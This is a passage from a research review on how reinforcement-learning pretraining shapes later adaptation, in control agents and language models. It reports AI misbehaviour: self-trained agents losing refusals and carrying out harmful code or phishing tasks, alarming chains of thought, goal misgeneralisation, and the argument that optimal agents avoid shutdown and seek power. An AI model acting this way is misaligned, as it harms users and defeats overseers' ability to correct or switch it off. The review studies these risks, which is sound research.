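If pretraining moves an agent towards ever more unusual behaviour, holding it near the average of what it has learned should help with most tasks. Schubert, Benjamins and colleagues (2022), in *POLTER*, tested this idea, which they took from the theorem that the average of the skills is the best place to start for the worst possible reward. Their method saves seven copies of the policy during pretraining, most of them early on, and adds a penalty to the training loss:

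α · D(π̃ ‖ π).

Here π is the current policy, π̃ is a mixture that follows one of the saved policies at random in each episode, D is the KL divergence, and α sets the strength of the pull.

On Laskin and colleagues' benchmark, POLTER raised ProtoRL's score from 0.56 to 0.77 of an expert's and RND's from 0.70 to 0.77. An agent with no pretraining scored 0.55. These scores average the middle half of the runs to limit the influence of outliers. Schubert and colleagues report an average gain of 19% for the knowledge-based and data-based methods, although the gains they list for these five methods average 17%. Competence-based methods gained little, and one lost 7%, probably because they already average over their skills.

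Agents with POLTER visited a slightly narrower range of states than agents without it, so better exploration does not explain the gains. In a simple plane where the agent must reach a target at an unknown position, the best starting policy is to go to the centre, and POLTER kept the agent's policy closer to this.

Schubert and colleagues also tried a task far from the average. They pretrained agents to control a pendulum, then rewarded them either for balancing it upright or for spinning it as fast as possible. Spinning requires extreme behaviour that takes the pendulum through unusual states. POLTER consistently helped with balancing. On spinning, it made RND slightly worse and hurt a newer skill-learning method, but it still helped ProtoRL considerably, so distance from the average cannot fully explain the results. The experiment had only two tasks and no numerical measure of their distance,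 so it cannot show how quickly performance falls between them.

### Does enough training on the user's reward remove the effect?

In the house, the robot takes longer to find a rare place than a common one, so performance is lower at first when the owner wants a rare place. Once the robot has found it, it performs as well as it does for any other place. After 20 episodes, the robot has a 64% chance of having found a common place and an 11% chance of having found a rare one. After 1,000 episodes, both chances exceed 99%. The measured effect of pretraining would therefore be large in a test with a small fixed budget of episodes and almost zero in a test of final performance.

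Ye, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*, prove a similar result about how much pretraining can help. They compare an agent that knows the exact distribution of the tasks it will face with one that knows nothing about it. For some sets of tasks, the informed agent's total regret is still at least a sixteenth of the other's once there are enough episodes. They suspect that the two regrets become almost equal. Pretraining gives the agent a fixed amount of information, but the agent needs more as it tries to get closer to optimal performance.

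With a limited number of episodes, K, pretraining can help much more. Their algorithm learns a policy for each of many sampled tasks and keeps a small set that covers nearly all of them. When the user arrives, it follows the policy with the highest predicted reward and discards it as soon as the observed rewards differ too much from the prediction. Its regret grows roughly as

√(C · K),

where C is the smallest number of tasks that together account for a share 1 − 1/√K of all requests. For 100 episodes with an owner that share is 90%, and the ten common places are enough. For 10,000 episodes it is 99%, which takes about 91 of the 100 places. The longer the agent works for one user, the less it gains from knowing which requests are common.

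Ye and colleagues assume that practice tasks and users' tasks come from the same distribution, and they leave open what happens when they don't. Their result therefore limits the long-run benefit of good preparation, but not the harm from bad preparation. If none of the saved policies suits the user, their algorithm discards them all. The agent then has to learn a new behaviour, and the outcome depends on whether its network can still learn one.

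An agent first trained on something else can do worse on a new task than an agent that starts from scratch, even with a generous training budget. This is called negative transfer. *Reset & Distill* (2024) reports it for a simulated robot arm that learned three tasks in a row: sweeping an object into a hole, pushing one past a wall, and closing a window. The arm trained for 3 million steps on each task, 30 times the budget in Laskin and colleagues' benchmark. With every method compared, success at the pushing task stayed well below its level without the earlier training.

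One possible cause is loss of plasticity, in which a network that has trained for a long time becomes less able to learn. *Reset & Distill* argues that how well an agent learns a task can also depend on which task came before it, so loss of plasticity is not the whole explanation. Designers chose all three rewards in the experiment, so it is only indirect evidence about self-generated tasks. DIAYN's score of 11 on the arm, compared with 116 without pretraining, is more direct evidence of negative transfer. But training stopped after 100,000 steps, so we can't tell whether the agent would have caught up.

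Training on the user's reward can also make an agent forget useful skills from pretraining. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) describes agents that had to complete new tasks before they reached the ones they had practised. The more new tasks came first, the less the practice helped, and even one reduced the benefit considerably. Similarly, a household robot that has practised clearing tables might forget how while it learns to climb the stairs to the dining room. Agents forgot less when training also penalised changes to important weights or kept them imitating their old policy.

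For control agents, the evidence is strong for an effect within a fixed budget but much weaker for a permanent one. An agent that keeps exploring and can still learn should eventually recover from a poor prior, but most existing benchmarks stop too early to show whether real networks do.

### When the environment changes as well

Distance between distributions can also describe changes in the environment's physical rules. Simchowitz and colleagues extend their bound to environments whose states and transitions are partly unknown, and Ye and colleagues' tasks can differ in transitions as well as rewards. Adaptation matters more when transitions can differ, because the same action can have opposite effects in two environments that look the same at first. Ye and colleagues prove that in some sets of environments, an agent that cannot adapt loses on average at least half of the maximum possible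 reward, however it was trained. When such losses are unacceptable, they recommend training in an environment close to the real one rather than in a wide variety of others.

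## Does pretraining limit later rewards in language models too?

Pretraining limits what a reward can teach a language model, because the reward can make an answer more likely only after the model has produced it. But this limit can move, because once a reward has made one kind of answer common, the model may start to produce harder answers that build on it.

A language model first learns, without any user's reward, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. Developers then usually train it to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) before they apply reinforcement learning. The model's policy gives each possible answer y to a prompt a probability π(y), and the reward scores the finished answer. In mathematics and programming, a computer program can often supply the reward, which is 1 if the answer matches the known solution or the code passes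 its tests, and 0 otherwise.

The comparison with control agents fails in the first phase. The household robot chose what to practise during its month alone, but a language model sets itself no tasks in pretraining. It learns from what people wrote, so its prior over rewards comes from people. The robot also had to learn how its environment responds, which a language model writing a single answer does not, because each token it writes is added to the text.

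But a language model does face the problem of rewards for whole trajectories, where uniform search was hopeless. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible answers of 20 tokens. Learning from a reward is feasible only because pretraining has concentrated probability on a tiny fraction of them.

### How far can a reward move the model?

Developers often penalise the model for moving away from its starting policy, π₀. Training then maximises

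Σ π(y) r(y) − β D(π ‖ π₀),

where r(y) is the reward for answer y, D is the KL divergence, and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers and makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this definition for r(y) and substituting it into the objective gives

β log Z − β D(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. π* multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r(y)/β), then rescales the results so they sum to 1.

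Suppose the correct answer earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

| Probability before training | Probability at the optimum | Average number of tries to find it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 100 |
| 0.001 | 96% | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 69% | 10,000 |
| 0.00001 | 18% | 100,000 |
| 0.000001 | 2% | 1,000,000 |

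Weakening the penalty to β = 0.06 would raise the rarest answer's probability at the optimum to about 95%. Only an answer that starts with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero for every β.

The last column describes a separate obstacle. If the model gives the correct answer with probability p, it needs 1/p independent tries on average to produce it once, just as the robot needed 1/ρ(g) episodes to find its goal. Until then every answer earns 0, so the reward provides no basis for favoring one answer over another, and lowering β does not shorten the search. GRPO, a common algorithm, draws a group of answers to each prompt and strengthens those that score above the group's average. With eight answers per group, the chance that at least one is correct is about 0.8% when p is 0.001 and 0.0008% when p is 0.000001.

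### Coverage

In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) use the largest value of π*(y)/π₀(y) to measure how well the starting model covers good answers. This coverage coefficient is about 960 for the answer with a starting probability of 0.001. They prove that any algorithm that explores by sampling from the model needs, up to constant factors, at least as many samples as the smaller of this coefficient and exp(R/β), where R is the maximum reward.

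For the one-in-a-million answer, the coefficient is only about 21,600, because the penalised optimum gives that answer just 2% of the time. A model that never finds the answer loses only about 0.002 by the penalised measure, but its user gets almost none of the available reward.

Rewards can be scarcer than samples, for example when an expert has to judge each answer. Foster and colleagues show that an algorithm that explores deliberately can get by with few judgements even when coverage is poor, but it still needs the computation to generate many candidates. Their proofs concern a simplified model in which training adjusts only the weights on a fixed set of features.

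Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask which property of a pretrained model predicts success when it has N tries and a checker keeps the best answer. The usual measure of pretraining is cross-entropy loss, which falls as the model gives more probability to the text it is learning to predict. Chen and colleagues instead look at the share of good answers that the model makes at least N times too rare:

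Cov_N = the probability that π(y)/π̂(y) ≥ N.

Here π is the distribution of answers in the training text, π̂ is the model, and y is an answer drawn from the text. A low value means good coverage, which Chen and colleagues prove is necessary and sufficient for this way of choosing answers to work.

Suppose the training text always answers each question correctly and in the same words. Model A gives the correct answer a probability of 1% on every question. Model B gives it a probability of 100% on 80% of questions and one in a million on the rest. Model B has the lower average loss, 2.8 against 4.6, and does far better with a single try. With 1,000 tries per question, model A solves practically every question and model B still solves only about 80%. Reinforcement learning can improve model A on every question, but model B almost never produces a correct answer to reward on a fifth of them.

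Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained models to reason about graphs. The models' fit to the training distribution kept improving, but their coverage sometimes got worse, and coverage better predicted success with many tries. The theory assumes that the training text contains correct answers reasonably often. The argument that coverage is necessary is also less complete for reinforcement learning than for choosing the best of N answers.

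Pretraining loss can still be a good predictor of performance after reinforcement learning when the models are otherwise alike. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games, then on examples of reasoning, and finally with a reward for solving chess puzzles. Models with lower pretraining loss were better at solving puzzles after reinforcement learning, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 in absolute value. They found the same pattern in 14 checkpoints of a language model trained on mathematical text. These results do not contradict Chen and colleagues, because they concern success on the first try and the models within each experiment learned from similar data.

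### The case that reinforcement learning only sharpens

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. Most test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 1% of tries. After training, it solves one in 90% of tries and never solves the other. Pass@1 rises from 1% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%.

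Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They tested open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, and versions of them trained by reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained versions did better with one try, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 percentage points with 128 tries. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one try (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 tries (pass@256) fell steadily.

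Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The original model solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one answer had valid reasoning. The trained model also solved 25, with valid reasoning for 23. They also found that the original model gave fairly high probability to the trained model's answers, but they checked this on only two problems.

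The KL penalty does not explain the narrowing, since Yue and colleagues trained without it, and adding it with a coefficient of 0.001 lowered pass@128 further. Making the trained model's answers more random did not close the gap either. Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's answers, raised performance at every k they tested. Imitation gives the model successful answers, so it does not have to find them by chance.

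Later experiments support parts of this account. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. It reports that the original model solved all 29 at least once in 64 tries. Short training mostly taught the model to format its answers properly, though another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41% even when the scoring ignored format.

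*Echo Chamber* (2025) pretrained models on known mixtures of mathematical text. Reinforcement learning then amplified one style of answer from the mixture and suppressed the others.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled the available methods more closely. They invented arithmetic puzzles with scrambled number symbols and trained three versions of a model to solve them: one working forwards, one backwards and one both ways. All three solved about 80% of short puzzles. After reinforcement learning on longer puzzles, the forward-only version levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only version at about 50%, but the version taught both methods reached at least 95% because it had learned which method suited which puzzle. None of the versions developed a new method, though they got better at using the ones they had.

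### The case that it can add abilities

Longer training or less familiar tasks can give a different result. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites the argument from ProRL, a 2025 project, that prolonged reinforcement learning solved some problems the original model had failed even with extensive sampling. *BroRL* (2025) explores a related approach in which the model makes more attempts at each prompt. This addresses the search problem directly, because more attempts are more likely to include a rare success.

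Researchers can tell whether an ability is new only if they know what the model saw in pretraining. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) therefore trained their own 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic problems, each requiring 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning never raised pass@128 on problems in this range, which the models could already solve with enough tries.

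Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models had solved only occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42%. The gains extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the original models almost never solved in 128 tries. Starting with problems that were far too hard did not work. An answer counted as correct only if every intermediate step was right, so guessing cannot explain the gains.

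Zhang and colleagues also varied how often pretraining included simple problems set in a second context, such as a school instead of a zoo. Reinforcement learning transferred harder reasoning to the second context when these problems made up 1% of pretraining, but not when they made up 0.1% or less. Much as in the robot's search for goals, pretraining had to include some relevant practice, but a small amount was enough.

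*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) separates knowing the parts of a task from being able to produce the whole. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings, moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. The models learned both almost perfectly but failed every test problem that combined them, even with 64 tries at each. Qu then gave some copies of the models 100 or 300 examples of combined problems before applying the same reinforcement learning to all copies. The table shows first-try success before and after reinforcement learning.

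| Model | No combined examples | 100 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6% → 45% | 75% → 99% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 48% | 55% → 98% | 96% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 5% → 31% | 19% → 87% |

Gemma improved without any combined examples because it had a few early successes. Before reinforcement learning, it solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries each. The other two models knew the parts just as well but made no progress. Testing the parts alone can also underestimate what a model can learn. Copies that had seen the second operation only inside combined problems failed almost every isolated test of it. Yet after 300 examples, reinforcement learning raised their success on combined problems to between 17% and 40%.

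Evidence from other tasks is mixed on whether models learn to combine skills unaided. Qu cites a 2025 experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models already knew two functions and learned, through reinforcement learning, to apply one to the result of the other. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each, but they almost always failed when a problem needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks carries over to the separate skills better than practice on the separate skills carries over to combined tasks.

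Rewards can also strengthen wrong answers. Shen and colleagues found that on easy chess puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly reinforced correct moves the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it brought some correct moves with an initial probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also made the model more confident in some wrong moves. A move with a probability of 4% turns up about once in 25 tries, so finding many of these correct moves may have required little search.

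### How a rare answer comes within reach

The results are easier to reconcile if the starting probabilities can change during training. Suppose a problem requires two independent steps, and the model gets each right once in 1,000 tries. It would then need about a million tries to get both right by chance. But if the model can practice on easier problems that reward each step separately, it can learn each step after about 1,000 tries and then solve the original problem often. The search rule still applies at every stage, but to the current model rather than the pretrained one.

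A strong KL penalty measured from the original policy would keep pulling this model back toward it. That policy gave the two-step answer a probability of one in a million, and with β = 0.1 the optimal policy gives it only 2%. A developer can reduce the penalty or measure it from a more recent policy to let the model move farther. The pretrained model then no longer sets a fixed limit, but it still determines which first steps the model can take under the penalty.

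*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports an emerging consensus that the result depends on how close the tasks are to the edge of the model's competence. This is a reasonable reading of the evidence, though the two sides tested different things. Yue and colleagues used real benchmarks in areas that pretraining covers heavily, while the clearest demonstrations of new abilities come from small models and artificial problems.

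The order of training may matter as well. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to intermediate checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model. By Qu's account, applying it directly to the checkpoints improved success with both one try and many, whereas supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning mainly sharpened the model. This difference cannot explain all of Yue and colleagues' results, because their mathematics models had no supervised fine-tuning between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

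### Can pretrained behaviour return?

Even after successful training, a model may drift back towards its earlier behaviour. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) calls this tendency elasticity. "Resist" in the title describes how the weights respond to training, and does not imply that the model wants to keep its old behaviour.

The paper uses compression to measure how much of a dataset's pattern a model has kept, because a model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits. When further training disturbs the model, its compression of a dataset changes in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If the pretraining text is 1,000 times as large as the set of examples used for alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend), the model's fit to the alignment examples should change about 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining text, so the model loses the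 newer behaviour first.

In the experiments, the effect was stronger with larger models and more pretraining data. However, the theory depends on an assumption about how patterns are distributed in the data, and the experiments did not follow the effect through a full cycle of pretraining and alignment. Elasticity contrasts with the forgetting seen in control agents, which can lose pretrained skills while learning a new task. Which behaviour disappears first may depend on how much training supported it and on what the later training rewards.

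### Models that write their own tasks

Some language models go through a later phase that is more like the robot's month alone. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a pretrained model writes programming exercises for itself and learns by solving them. It needs no human-written exercises, but it still relies on what it learned from human text and on a Python interpreter that checks the answers.

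Each exercise has a program, an input and an output. The model may have to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. As the proposer, the model sees some past exercises and writes a different one. Python runs the program and rejects invalid exercises. The same model then attempts the exercise several times as the solver.

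The solver's basic reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

An exercise that the solver always or never solves earns nothing. Among the others, the formula favours the hardest, which seems to conflict with the stated aim of rewarding moderate difficulty. But a very hard exercise often has no successes in a small number of attempts and then also earns nothing. If the true chance of success is p and the solver makes n attempts, the proposer's average reward is

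(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With eight attempts, this is highest when p is about 26%. That pushes the proposer toward writing exercises near the edge of the solver's competence, where Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that reinforcement learning could add abilities.

The method improved the average score on mathematics and programming tests by 5.7 points for a coding model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for one with 7 billion, and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. Practice on programming also raised the 7-billion-parameter coding model's mathematics score by 15.2 points, while coding models trained on human-written programming tasks gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average.

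Larger models gained more, which suggests that the benefit of self-written exercises still depends on the starting model. The transfer from programming to mathematics may also depend on what the two subjects have in common. An interpreter can check a program's output, but it cannot check whether an answer is kind or honest, or whether it is what a particular user had in mind. The proposer's reward does not encourage exercises that require such judgements.

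Zhao and colleagues also noticed that a version based on Llama-3.1-8B occasionally produced worrying chains of thought, the text a model writes while working out an answer. They called this an "uh-oh moment" and recommended research on safer training. These occasional examples do not show how common such output was or whether the self-written exercises caused it. They are also weaker evidence than a change in behaviour, because disturbing reasoning need not lead to a harmful action.

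### Does this practice make models less safe?

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured safety before and after this kind of training. They tested Absolute Zero models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, including general and coding versions. They also tested a 70-billion-parameter model from AgentGen, which creates environments and planning tasks for its own training. The last was a 7-billion-parameter model from SEAgent, which learns to use a computer by practising tasks related to its recent failures.

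Shao and colleagues tested the safety of models trained on tasks and data the models had generated themselves. Every model became less safe on the tests they gave it, which included harmful requests, requests for dangerous code, and risky situations for an agent. They also retrained two 7-billion-parameter models with the Absolute Zero method for 200 steps and tested them every 10 steps on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The share of safe responses tended to fall gradually as training went on.

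After self-training, SEAgent became less safe in most categories of a computer-use test. It had previously refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but it now carried out some of the instructions and no longer avoided the websites. This loss of refusals does not by itself show goal misgeneralisation, which would require the agent to have acquired a different goal.

The largest drop in safety with published percentages occurred without any change to the model's weights. Shao and colleagues gave a coding agent with 480 billion parameters a memory of strategies from its earlier work. Its refusal rate for requests to write harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests it successfully carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The agent had built this memory while working on SWE-bench, a set of software problems it did not write. A large decline in safety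 therefore doesn't require self-written tasks, although a decline through memory may have different causes from one through training.

Comparing a model before and after training can't show whether a change came from the source of the tasks or from narrow training in general. Elasticity is one possible explanation for the decline in AgentGen and SEAgent. Both started from models that had already been trained after pretraining, and any further training might have weakened their more recently learned refusals.

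This explanation fits the Absolute Zero models less well, because they started from base models, which have had little or no separate training in refusing requests. Their reward may have discouraged refusals more directly. An answer in the wrong format scores −1, a wrong answer in the right format scores −0.5, and only a correct answer earns the full reward. A model trained this way for long enough could learn to attempt whatever it is asked. If so, training on the same number of human-written exercises with the same scoring should do similar damage.

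Self-written exercises could still make matters worse. The proposer can change the mix of tasks during training, and developers have less control over that mix than over a fixed dataset. To test this, researchers could train copies of one model for the same length of time with the same reward, giving some copies self-written exercises and others human-written exercises of similar difficulty. If both groups became equally unsafe, the harm would come from the narrow training or its reward, and the self-written exercises would have added no more.

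## When does a mismatch produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal?

A mismatch can leave an agent with the wrong goal when something it practised in pretraining earns nearly all of the user's reward during adaptation but stops earning it later. The agent can also pursue the wrong goal if it keeps a drive from pretraining, such as curiosity, or treats a step towards the user's goal as the goal itself.

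### Telling a wrong goal from slow learning

In the earlier example, the household robot kept driving to the kitchen after its owner's cups had moved to the bedroom. A robot that is slow to learn would search room after room, and one that drives badly would get stuck on the stairs. Until the slow one finds the cups, all three get no reward, so their scores are the same.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose a test based on the agent's path. They compare how well the path fits an agent pursuing some goal, averaged over many possible goals, with how well it fits a policy chosen without regard to any goal. If the agent earns little reward but its path fits goal pursuit better, they call this goal misgeneralisation. In a 20-by-20 grid, paths that led to the goal's old position had a probability above 99.9% of coming from a goal-directed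 agent. For paths that wandered after an unfamiliar start, the probability was about 7%. The researchers constructed these paths by rule, and the calculation soon becomes infeasible in larger environments.

Most of the benchmark results in earlier sections do not answer this question. For example, DIAYN pretraining made the simulated arm far worse at its task, but the arm's low scores do not show whether it was pursuing any goal.

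### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and nothing else earns any. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin at the far right. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

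Training on varied levels had taught the agents to handle new obstacles, but the coin had always been at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more reliably. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to handle coins placed anywhere.

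Different parts of one agent can also learn different substitutes for the coin. These agents had one network that chose actions and another, the critic, that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were high at the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran through it in all 114 cases.

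"Move right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward contained no information about which goal the designers meant. Arguably, then, these agents had learned nothing wrong. The experiment matters for adaptation because it shows that a user's reward can be entirely correct and still leave the agent's goal undetermined.

A more practical objection is that the problem looks easy to fix if varying 2% of the levels is enough. *CoinRun* (2023) also reports that an agent generalised correctly when it kept learning on the test levels without reward there.

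### How rare can the separating cases be?

Later work found that 2% is sometimes far too little. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue a proxy goal there, such as reaching the corner of a maze, at the expense of the true goal. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that training stops at some policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. They prove that if the share of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than ε, training can stop at a policy that pursues the proxy goal in every level.

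Suppose the cups are outside the kitchen on 2% of the robot's errands during adaptation. A robot that always drives to the kitchen earns 98% of the available reward. If training only gets within 3% of the best score, the score doesn't rule out this robot. If the owner later keeps her cups outside the kitchen 90% of the time, this robot earns 10%. The theorem shows that training could produce such a robot, but not how likely this is.

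Minimax regret training changes which levels the agent sees. A second program, the adversary, looks for levels on which the current policy has the most regret, and the agent trains on those. The aim is to find

min over π of [ max over Λ of G(π; Λ) ],

where G(π; Λ) is the average regret of policy π on a mixture of levels Λ. If the agent can observe which level it is in, some policy is optimal on every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this optimum therefore loses at most ε on any mixture of levels, including the one it meets after training.

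Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three kinds of maze. In one, the agent had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner. In another, the cheese was usually on a dish. In the third, the agent collected keys to open chests. With ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels, agents pursued the proxy unless at least about 10% of the levels were distinguishing, or about 1% in the maze with the dish.

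Adversarial training needed fewer distinguishing levels. In the corner maze, every adversarial method tested taught the agent to go for the cheese when 1% of the levels were distinguishing. The most flexible adversary could edit levels as well as replay them. When given the exact regret, it produced agents that pursued the true goal in all three environments at every non-zero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

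In practice the adversary has to estimate regret, for example by comparing the agent's latest return with its best return so far on that level. In the maze with keys and chests, agents rarely earned a high return by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimate was too low to capture much of their regret there, and the editing adversary did worse than ordinary training. An adversary also can't help if levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one never occur and its edits can't create them. The method also assumes that the reward is correct on these rare levels, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge may not be true.

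Gupta and colleagues' uniform search also minimises worst-case regret, but over goals instead of levels. A robot that has practised reaching all 100 places in the house equally often can still confuse the cups with the kitchen, because changing its destination does not change where the cups are.

### How pretraining could favour a proxy

The agents in the CoinRun and minimax-regret experiments receive the designers' reward throughout training, with no reward-free pretraining, so the results show how an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, but not how often self-generated tasks cause this. Jabri and colleagues' agent did start with self-generated tasks, and it later stopped just short of the object its user wanted. It could still collect reward where it stopped, so this is weak evidence of goal misgeneralisation.

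We can estimate what pretraining might add by applying the KL-penalty formula from the previous section to the robot's routines. The formula multiplies each routine's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the routine's average reward. Suppose the robot practised driving to rooms, so before adaptation it is nine times as likely to choose the routine "go to the kitchen" as "go to the cups". If every cup is in the kitchen, both routines earn 1 and the ratio stays at nine to one. If the cups are elsewhere on a share α of errands, the kitchen routine earns 1 − α and the ratio is divided by exp(α/β). The table shows the result for β = 0.1.

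| Errands with cups outside the kitchen | "Go to the kitchen" | "Go to the cups" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 10% |
| 2% | 88% | 12% |
| 10% | 77% | 23% |
| 22% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 6% | 94% |

If pretraining makes the proxy k times as likely as the intended goal, the two become equally likely when α = β log k. Practice therefore raises the share of separating errands needed for adaptation, and a weaker penalty lowers it. With β = 0.01, 2.2% of errands would be enough instead of 22%. Without a penalty, sufficiently thorough training would favour the cups whenever α is above zero, but at exactly zero the reward would still not distinguish between the two goals.

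This calculation covers two fixed routines. A real network might learn something between them, or one might be much easier to learn than the other. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that depend on simpler features or bring reward more often than the intended goal.

### Drives that stay in the reward

An agent can also pursue something its user never asked for because a practice reward from pretraining is still active. A developer may have a good reason to keep such a reward. When the user's reward is sparse, for example, a novelty bonus keeps the agent exploring until it finds some of the user's reward.

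Suppose the owner gives the robot 1 point for each cup it fetches, and each fetch takes 30 steps. The robot earns about 0.033 points per step. If it also gets a novelty bonus of 0.05 points per step for standing in front of a television showing random noise, it earns more by standing there than by fetching cups.

The obvious remedy is to switch the bonus off when the user's reward arrives, as Laskin and colleagues' benchmark does. The bonus then affects the agent only through the habits it has already produced, which training on the user's reward can change. This works less well if the agent needs to keep exploring, or if it trains on the user's reward for too few steps to lose those habits.

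Empowerment, the agent's control over future states, is a more worrying drive to leave in place than novelty, because it does not fade as the agent becomes familiar with its environment, whereas a novelty bonus usually does. Empowerment is also useful for many other goals. For example, a robot with a full battery and access to every room can fetch cups, water plants or do whatever else its owner asks.

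Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, make this idea precise. They define the power of a state as the average, over many possible rewards, of how well an optimal agent could do from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V(s) − r(s)].

V(s) is the highest expected discounted return from state s. Subtracting r(s) removes the reward for the state the agent already occupies, and the factor in front keeps the result on the same scale as a single step's reward. Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave, such as a locked cupboard for a robot, has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can move in one step to any of n places and stay there has a power of n/(n + 1), the expected value of the largest of n such numbers. With a hundred places, that is about 0.99.

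The formula therefore measures how well a position prepares an agent for a reward that hasn't been specified yet. On average, the robot would do best if it were in a position that leaves it many options when its owner specifies the reward.

The theorems concern agents that already have a reward. Suppose the robot can remain in any of 100 places or be switched off for good, which makes 101 possible final states. If a reward gives each state a different value and those values are shuffled among the states, the highest value lands on "switched off" in only one of every 101 arrangements. In the other 100, a robot that maximises its long-run average reward avoids being switched off. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this argument for environments in which one set of options contains a copy of another.

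### What the theorems leave open

The theorems describe optimal policies in environments with a finite number of fully observed states. A trained network is rarely optimal, and its training may never have included the choice between being switched off and continuing to run. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to extend to such agents, but they don't prove it.

We also learn little about the rewards people choose by counting rewards. An owner doesn't pick a reward at random, and she can give a high value to the robot switching off when she asks. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but add that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

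The theorems also don't show that reward-free pretraining creates a drive for power. In many benchmarks, each episode restarts from the same kind of state, so an agent gains nothing by keeping its options open for a reward that arrives in a later episode. An agent that avoids being switched off because staying on helps it fetch cups is still pursuing its user's reward, even if the method is unwelcome. It has the wrong goal only if it keeps seeking control when control no longer helps it get the reward.

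Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal policies would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, but they had no formal account of when seeking power disempowers others.

### Harm to bystanders

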